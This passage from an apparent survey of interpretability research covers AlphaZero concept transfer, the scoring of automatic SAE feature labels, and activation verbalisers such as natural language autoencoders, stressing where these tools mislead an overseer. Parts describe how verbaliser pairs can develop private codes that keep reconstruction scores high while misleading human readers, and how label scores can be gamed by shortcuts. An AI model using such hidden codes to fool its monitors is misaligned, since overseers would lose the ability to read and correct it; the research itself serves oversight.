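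Later studies made look-ahead more plausible but did not settle how much it matters. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes work by Jenner and colleagues, who found a learned look-ahead computation in Leela, an open-source chess engine. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network may compute something that doesn't determine its move. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether AlphaZero used the concepts they found, and they acknowledge that probing shows only correlation. They also searched for patterns without human labels and could not explain most of the ones they found in the later layers.

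### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels. They selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activation on the chosen line and z⁻ is the activation on a rejected one. For plans that worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

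This produced many candidates, which then had to pass two filters.

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
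- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in the network's activations on human games, and then from patterns in its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both. Four of the world's best players, each a current or former holder of some form of world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

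All four players improved. Three of them, given 12 puzzles in each round, went from 0 to 5 correct, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a puzzle in which AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice sound. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its natural square. That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards. For another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a later one.

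The gains are encouraging, but they don't show that the players learned these particular concepts. The machine student was compared with a control that used random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had no such control, so they may only have learned to expect surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it.

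The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is also less direct than in Othello. The directions separate lines that AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected, and training on them improved a weaker version. The preprint reports an intervention in which strengthening a concept's direction helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, but the intervention covered only concepts that people had already labelled.

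"Novel" has a limited meaning here too. The filter detects patterns that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't test whether people could have had the same ideas. Some of the plans combine elements players know from other situations, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the positions for one concept have in common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. A different network that played standard chess at grandmaster level fell close to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. AlphaZero's concepts might also depend on familiar positions.

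### From boards to language

Checking a new set of labels for Othello took only a small change to a program. Alternative labels are harder to check for an honesty probe in a language model, because nobody can compute the true label for every sentence under every rival concept, and there may be no short list of rivals to try. If the probe scores poorly, it could mean that the model doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest sentences, that it stores the distinction in another form, or that the labels are wrong.

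These studies also don't give a rate for language models. Researchers chose the two systems partly because they could check the answers, and a successful reinterpretation is more likely to become well known than a failed one. The AlphaZero filtering figures don't provide a rate either. Nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed the novelty test, but they came from positions researchers had selected because strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about them.

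## Inspection of automatic feature labels and tests of their scores

No program can compute the right label for a feature in a language model, so some researchers have read the texts that activate a feature to judge whether its automatic label describes them. Others have tested the scores that researchers usually use instead.

### From activating text to a score

To label a feature, researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record how strongly the feature responds to each token. They keep some of the passages that activate the feature. Kim and colleagues used 20 per feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength, to include weak responses as well as strong ones. The explainer writes a label from the passages, and the scorer then tests it, usually in one of three ways.

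In *simulation*, the scorer predicts a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a, where a bar marks an average over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Suppose a feature responds to the four words "I drank black coffee" with 0, 0, 2 and 6, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 6 and 10. The last two predictions are too high, but they rise on the same words as the feature's responses, so the correlation r is about 0.96, whereas a useless label gives a correlation near zero.

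In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are examples of what the label describes. Both tests produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers can summarise as balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ · (P₊[yes] + P₋[no])

Here P₊[yes] is the share of activating items that the scorer accepts, and P₋[no] is the share of non-activating items that it rejects. If a test has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, a scorer that always answers yes has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

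A high score shows that the label helps to predict the feature, but not that the subject model uses the distinction the feature represents. Researchers knew of related problems before SAEs became common, and Chen (2026) cites two of the earlier studies in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that an explanation depends on which texts researchers search for the strongest activations. Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that an explanation can get a high simulation score and still miss a unit's causal role in the model.

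### Three experts and 16,384 features

In a case study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours examining one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9B, with labels from three explainers. They first compared pairs of features with similar directions, looking for concepts that the SAE had divided arbitrarily. They then judged whether the labels fitted the passages. Where the labels did not fit, they decided whether the explainers had missed a surface pattern or a context, or whether the passages had no coherent pattern.

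Each expert put about a hundred features into a final category by hand. Classifiers trained on those decisions then sorted the remaining features. The table gives the final totals, with the number sorted by hand in brackets.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Labels missed a surface pattern | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
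| Labels missed a context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

By these totals, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained, about 5 to 9% had labels that missed a visible pattern, and 43.5 to 46.5% had no coherent pattern. The middle group is the closest to a count of mismatches, because a person could see something in the passages that the labels left out. But it rests on only five decisions by the first expert, nine by the second and six by the third. The first two experts' totals for missed surface patterns differ by a factor of 17.

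Kim and colleagues checked the sorting against a reference set of 233 features, which one author labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results over the five categories, with 1 as a perfect score. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' 0.23 to 0.29. The classifiers probably do better than this on the whole SAE, since the system had selected ambiguous features to show the experts. Even so, nearly all of the 16,384 final category assignments come from the classifiers, which scored lower than the experts.

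The experts found no coherent pattern in only 18 to 24% of the features they sorted by hand, about half the share in the final totals. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the first stage targeted split concepts, which are rare in the SAE but common among the features sorted by hand. Without them, the share with no coherent pattern is 26 to 29%. The rest of the gap could come from classifier errors or other effects of the selection. Checking a random sample of the automatically sorted features would help distinguish these explanations, and one of the experts suggested adding such a check to the system.

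### What "no coherent pattern" can mean

An expert's verdict of "no coherent pattern" means that the expert looked at about 20 short passages for roughly a minute and didn't find what they had in common. It doesn't establish that the feature responds at random.

Expert judgments of labels can be uncertain. For one feature, the explainers had agreed on the word "missing". An expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. Later the same expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, because this expert had read the proposed labels before the passages. But the expert may instead have overlooked a real pattern on the first reading.

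Some distinctions may not be visible in the passages. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that a feature can have a precise computational role, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without corresponding to any recognisable group of words. They compared each feature's direction with the model's weights to see which output tokens it makes more likely. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen".

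When Liu and Deng switched off 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score for the associated word nearly always changed more than when they switched off a comparable feature from outside the group. This confirms that the features in the group have the effects expected from their weights. The size of the group is less informative, because Liu and Deng set each of their three thresholds at the median of one layer. A feature outside the group may still represent something broader than a few related tokens or have another function in the model.

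A feature might also respond to two unrelated things, and a reader looking for one pattern would find none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need a category of their own. The 43.5 to 46.5% therefore includes both noise and distinctions that people couldn't recognise, in proportions nobody has measured. The experts may also have been too strict. They identified only 55 to 75% of the features that the reference set counted as well explained, and they disagreed with one another mainly over whether a feature was well explained or had no pattern.

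Automatic scores erred in the opposite direction. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the procedure accepted 58% of the features with no coherent pattern, according to the reference set, as well explained.

### Splitting and absorption

The first expert found two features that each looked fine alone. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The other was active only on "state". When the two were compared, the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". If that feature was inactive, an overseer who relied on its label would conclude that the text contained no "sta" words, even if it contained "state".

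A larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones. The split isn't arbitrary, and can be useful, if each narrower feature covers a recognisable part of the original concept. The "sta" feature has a different problem, a gap that its description doesn't suggest. Researchers call this *absorption* because the narrower feature has taken over some of the broader one's cases.

The SAE's training rewards this arrangement because it uses fewer active features. Suppose the model's activation for "state" is the sum of a direction s, for words beginning with "sta", and a direction t, for the particular word. An SAE with separate features for s and t needs both to rebuild s + t. A single "state" feature that points along s + t reconstructs the activation equally well on its own, so training turns the "sta" feature off for that word. In that case the model still represents "state"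 as a "sta" word, and the exception exists only in the SAE.

The same thing can happen with concepts that matter more to an overseer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that the passages that activate a "harmful requests" feature can't show whether it is active on all harmful requests. For each feature, they therefore gave a language model 15 activating passages and asked it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active.

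In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had automatic scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts written to imitate their real examples, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain the failures, because people who didn't know where a text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples.

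About 6% of high-scoring features miss at least half of the cases they appear to cover. This rate applies only to fairly common features that also respond to short excerpts. Tian and colleagues had to exclude the rest, which made up nearly four fifths of the million-feature SAE. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, so an overseer who trains a wider SAE to get finer labels may get less dependable features.

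Tian and colleagues left the automatic labels out of their prompts because, in early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, they think the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

### Coffee features and a coffin

Researchers have to change a feature and watch the output to find out whether its label describes what the subject model does with it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this for features that a language model had labeled, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

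The first example, a layer-18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", worked well. It responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

In layer 29, a feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, and the model normally used the word "coffin" in its continuation. With the feature suppressed, it used words like "casket" instead.

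This result includes evidence from the subject model as well as from the label. The model was still writing about a burial, so suppressing the feature changed its choice of word but not its topic. That fits "coff" and doesn't fit "coffee". The evidence is thin because it comes from very few prompts and from strong suppression, at a setting ten times as large as the one that made the model order coffee.

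A label like this can pass a detection test. Suppose the test uses 50 passages that activate the feature, 48 about coffee and two about coffins, and 50 random passages that mention neither. A scorer given the label "coffee" accepts the 48 and rejects all the random ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ · (0.96 + 1), or 98%. The score is high because, as with the harm probe, the two concepts agree on nearly every test item.

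Several other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to photographic exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison", so it seems to respond to a setting in which someone drinks something. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

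Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features from the same layer. They wrote a set of ten terms to suit each label and checked which feature responded most strongly to each set, after adjusting for the features' different ranges. Only two of the five sets produced the strongest response in the feature they were written for. An overseer choosing among these features by their labels would often choose the wrong one.

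Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, and they selected these cases as warnings, so the study does not provide a failure rate.

### Two names for the same reasoning step

A feature can also have more than one reasonable label. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features on the reasoning of the model ORZ-7B. Each feature was meant to capture a kind of reasoning step. A language model named the features from example sentences, and one person then named them from the same examples without seeing the language model's names.

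Eight pairs of names matched exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed. Venhoff and colleagues regard this as strong validation. But where the names differed, the person tended to name the subject matter, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the language model named the kind of thinking, as in "Applying Known Formulas". In the one pair that disagreed, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and the language model wrote "Stating Intermediate Results".

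This may be because the prompt told the language model to identify the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences, so it would have looked for one even if they were grouped by subject matter. Venhoff and colleagues consider the functional names better suited to their purpose, but no one has compared either set of names with the model on sentences that fit one name and not the other. For example, a sentence that applies a known formula to a loan fits only the language model's name, while one that estimates a density by comparison with water fits only the person's. Testing the feature on many such sentences would show which name describes it better.

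The features themselves are fairly dependable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained the SAE from five random starting points, an average of 93% of the features matched between each pair of runs. The model's activations therefore contain some stable grouping of sentences, but how to label the groups remains an open question.

### High scores without reading the label

Because people can inspect so few features, most studies of SAEs rely on scores. Chen tested whether a rule that ignores the label could get a high score. The test used 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

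The weakness is in how the software marks tokens. In an activating passage, it marks tokens that reach at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with *any* activation in the activating passages, rounded up. Suppose a typical activating passage has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero elsewhere. It gets one mark, because only the first token reaches 3, while each non-activating passage gets three. Anyone who notices this can answer "no" whenever there are three marks, ignoring both the label and the text.

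This counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the LLM scorers that read the labels. The rule had an advantage in this comparison because Chen supplied the number of marks that the non-activating passages carry. A version that worked out this number from the unlabelled passages in each run reached 0.905. In a test planned in advance on 500 new features, it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the LLM scorers. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show which method did better.

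Simulation has a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts most of its stored GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Without using a label, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732.

The LLM scorers did not necessarily take these shortcuts. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. The balanced accuracy of the scorer that Chen could rerun, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001. A scorer from the Gemini family accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have relied on position, but neither scorer appeared to count marks.

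Chen's results therefore cast more doubt on the absolute level of a score than on comparisons between features. A score of 0.84 is unimpressive when a rule with no access to the label gets 0.97 on the same items. Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, but the test for this was weak. When Chen added a position cue to the data for about half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

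### Scores that depend on the set-up

The order of the features is fragile for another reason. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices that researchers make when they score labels: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer, and the wording of the label. They also compared SAE designs, which is what many studies use the scores for. They did this for two language models and four kinds of score.

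The four choices together always accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. If one paper reports a better SAE score than another, the difference may come from the examples.

To measure how well individual features kept their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

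ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature))

An ICC near 1 means that each feature gets nearly the same score every time, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score barely helps predict its next one. When only the random draw changed, simulation had an ICC of about zero in both models. The averages over all features didn't reveal this, because they stayed fairly steady while individual features' scores rose and fell. In simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten from another, which is a serious problem for an overseer who uses scores to decide which features to trust.

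Scores were steadier when only the wording of the label changed. Detection had an ICC of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other, and simulation had similar values, so these two tests respond to a label's meaning and not just its wording. Fuzzing had ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27.

Score changes are harder to interpret when they result from changing the body of text. A feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia because it is specialised. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is an unlikely explanation.

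### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

All these tests rely on the assumption that there is something in the model to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption by replacing the trained weights of the Pythia family of language models with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations, then ran the usual labelling and fuzzing pipeline.

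For the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider in smaller models. In a control experiment, each token received a new random code every time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations. Scores then fell close to chance.

The labels for the random networks may be correct. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word and an explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in how each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. Those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract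 concepts, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference.

A feature can thus have an accurate label and a high score even if the network has learned no distinction at all. Label scores therefore can't provide the evidence about the subject model that the question of mismatches requires. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as interventions like the one with the coffin.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they forced every feature's direction to stay close to its random starting direction. The labels for this SAE scored 0.88 on a detection test, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The constraint still left the SAE room to learn, because each direction could turn by about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8) and the part of the SAE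 that decides when each feature is active could learn freely. When they randomised that part, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and an explainer would then label distinctions the model doesn't make. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

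Another check is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed and see whether the same features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random version of GPT-2 also get high detection scores but don't reappear. Retraining could therefore catch unstable features that have high label scores.

Checking whether features reappear in a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) could also cast doubt on many features in trained models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one hurt the language model's predictions. In trained GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was one direction that accounts for most of the variance in GPT-2's activations. An SAE can rebuild this direction from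 many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. When Delisle and Tan handled the direction separately, most of the top features in the affected models reappeared.

This problem was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, the model in the study with three experts, where about 90% of the most important features recurred. This instability is therefore unlikely to explain why those experts found no pattern in so many features, although Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs and looked at a different layer.

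### Real labels against shuffled ones

These results do not show that labels carry no information. To test whether they do, Chen built new passages for 49 GPT-2 features, cutting each passage at a random point so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these passages, the rule that always picks the middle token had a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, predicted the activations once from each feature's real label and once from another feature's label.

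The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled labels, and the real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, showed the same pattern more weakly, with averages of 0.194 and 0.019. Only the labels had changed, so they must account for the difference.

The labels carry some information, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variance in a feature's activations. Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer, which could misjudge how strongly a feature responds even with a perfect label.

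A shuffled label is also a weak baseline. "References to coffee" would predict the "coff" feature far better than a label about baseball would, but it would still be wrong about coffins. To detect that mistake, a test has to compare the label with a similar one, such as "words containing coff", on passages where the two lead to different predictions.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closer to this with a human test. Annotators saw a label and two passages with similar meanings, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. Such a pair could reveal the error in the coffee label, because a passage about espresso fits "coffee" but doesn't contain "coff". With labels from the best explainer, which had been trained with feedback from the features' activations, annotators were right on an average of 43.67 pairs out of 50 and wrong about one time in eight. With descriptions from activation oracles,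 which put a model's activations into free text, they were right on an average of 31.67, where guessing would give 25.

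## Experiments that give the subject model knowledge its reader lacks

An activation verbaliser, or reader, is a language model with its own knowledge and tendencies. If its description of a subject model's activation mentions Pakistan, the idea may come from the activation, from the text the subject was processing, or from the reader itself. Researchers can separate these sources by training one of the two models on facts that the other was not trained on.

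### Four ways to turn an activation into text

*Patchscopes* needs no training when the reader is a copy of the subject. Researchers take the subject's activation for the last token of an input and substitute it for x in a prompt such as "The official currency of x". The reader then completes the sentence. Researchers usually repeat this at every layer of the reader, which gives one answer per layer.

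*Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) trains the reader to answer questions from the activations of all the input's tokens at one layer. Researchers know the correct answers from the original text. For example, if an instruction told the subject to speak in metaphors about art, the reader learns to give that answer when asked how the assistant will express itself. An *activation oracle* is a similar question-answering reader whose training also includes yes-or-no questions and predicting the text before or after the activation.

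These three methods start from a question or an unfinished sentence, and its wording can suggest an answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues gave a LIT reader the activations for a phrase about a New Zealand coin. The reader gave the New Zealand dollar instead when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel" when the question strongly asserted that it was the shekel.

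A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the kind of verbaliser that Anthropic used in its audit, gets only a general request to describe the activation. If AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor, h the activation and z the text, training minimises the average squared distance between h and its reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives a score of 1.

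This objective doesn't require z to be readable. In early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. The researchers therefore added a warm start, which trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries, and the verbaliser kept the layout of those summaries. The prompt for the summaries asked Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The researchers say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The reconstruction score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start alone, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

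A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns its first vocabulary from one model's guesses about what another model is thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which later training did little to correct bad guesses. An NLA that started from implausible descriptions scored 0.68 on reconstruction after training, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but an LLM judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

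### Questions the input text already answers

Developers had tested Patchscopes and LIT on general knowledge. For example, the subject processes a phrase about the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues ran six such tests and added a comparison in which the reader saw the original phrase but no activation.

With Llama 3.1 8B as both subject and reader, LIT averaged 64% correct, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only reader 64%. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 61%, 27% and 68%. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the reader has learned anything about the subject beyond what the subject was processing.

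The activations contain enough information for a reader to answer this way. Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and it could often do so almost word for word when given a full layer. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the rebuilt text also averaged 64%. A reader that worked by recovering the input would therefore do just as well as the LIT readers, though this doesn't prove that they work that way.

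### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to give the subject knowledge that the input text doesn't contain. It is a set of 72 invented people with six attributes each, such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They trained the subject on 500 biographies and interviews per person. At test time the subject processed only "My name is" and the name, and the reader had to supply one of that person's attributes.

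The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the facts among the people, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, including the names, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the first version and 3% in the second. When Li and colleagues scored the second version's wrong answers against the original, unshuffled facts, 94% of the countries matched. Where the subject's training data gave France, the reader answered with the country stereotypically associated with the name. This is a mismatch of the replaced kind if the subject had learned the shuffled facts, but Li and colleagues report a check of the subject's learning only for the third version.

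In that version, both verbalisers scored zero, as mentioned earlier, although the trained subject got 50% to 92% of the answer tokens right when asked directly, depending on the attribute.

The zeros show that the readers missed what the subject knew, but the activations may not have contained that knowledge. A model can know a person's favourite food without retrieving it every time it processes the name. Li and colleagues tested for this with a linear probe in a later experiment, which used 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe got 18 to 38% right on 40 people it had not trained on, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. With only 40 people, 18% is about seven correct answers, and guessing would give about four. The activations probably contained the facts for some attributes, such as food, but the evidence is weak for others.

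### When only the reader knows

The later experiment also trained the reader. In one arrangement, the reader learned about 160 of the people and the researchers tested it on the other 40, whom only the subject knew. In another, the reader had encountered these people, but the subject, an ordinary Llama model, had not. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six attributes in each experiment with Llama.

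| Facts | Who had learned them | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Subject | 0.00–0.42 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Shuffled | Subject | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.08 |
| Made up | Subject | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up, at most ten answers | Subject; reader knew other people from the same set | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Made up, at most ten answers | Reader only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

If the reader were only translating the subject's activations, the last row would be zero, because those activations could contain a name but not a favourite sport the subject had never learned.

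Chance could account for much of that row. A reader that has learned the ten possible answers and picks one at random will be right about one time in ten, which is close to LIT's lowest score of 0.12. Patchscopes has a further advantage because it counts as correct if the right answer appears at any of the reader's layers. If its layers produced five different answers from a list of ten, it would be right half the time without any information about the person, which would match its highest score of 0.50.

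Li and colleagues measured this advantage on the shuffled people. They sampled answers from a text-only model as many times as Patchscopes has layers and counted a hit if any answer was right. The text-only model scored 0.19 for both sport and board game, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success on those two attributes needed no activations.

The last two rows of the table are also similar, although the last row is the only one of the two where the reader had learned about the people being tested. This would be expected if the reader mostly guessed from a list it had learned. LIT's 0.45 for favourite food is harder to explain as guessing, unless one food was much more common than the others.

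Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, which weakens the evidence that the reader recalled the right fact about each person. But even if "Zephyrball" was a lucky guess, the reader still supplied the answer, because the subject had never seen that word. An overseer would have received a specific, confident statement about the subject that came from the reader.

### Accurate reconstruction from misleading words

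An NLA's description has to be good enough to rebuild the activation, but it can meet that requirement and still mislead a human reader. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it wrote, and its reconstructor swapped them back before using the text. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but a person reading the text would mistake every trademark dispute for a copyright dispute.

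Denamganaï proves the general case. Let σ be any consistent relabelling that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be undone. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and let the reconstructor undo it first. The round trip is then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The relabelling cancels out, so every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. A high reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly. The output checks in the Latin example had the same weakness, since both dictionaries passed all of them, including the reversed one.

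The proof doesn't show that training will produce such a code, and the warm start pushes the pair towards ordinary English. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that codes can develop in small models trained on template stories with known facts. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor still relied on the true claims but made little use of the false wording, so that wording was a private convention of the original pair.

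Large NLAs show much less of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï took two released NLAs and gave each one's texts to the other's reconstructor. With texts from the NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the other NLA's reconstructor did about as well as its own at telling true statements from false ones. With texts from the NLA trained on Gemma-3-12B, its own reconstructor scored 12 percentage points higher than the other in one version of the test, but lower in another.

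### True accounts and near misses

A description in plain English may still leave out what an overseer needs. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real conversations for each of the two subject models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for, and then up to eight versions of it with one or two claims changed. An LLM judge read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the description supported.

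A judge can sometimes spot the true account from its style, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of a different conversation. If s is the share of rivals that the true account beats with the right description and f is the share it beats with the wrong one, the gain is (s − f)/(1 − f), the fraction of the gap between f and a perfect score that is closed. For Qwen, s was 0.615 and f was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92 to 100%.

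The descriptions were much more useful when the rivals were accounts of other conversations, and the Qwen judge scored 0.857 in that case. The descriptions convey a conversation's subject and general character but few of the details that distinguish a true account from one that is nearly right.

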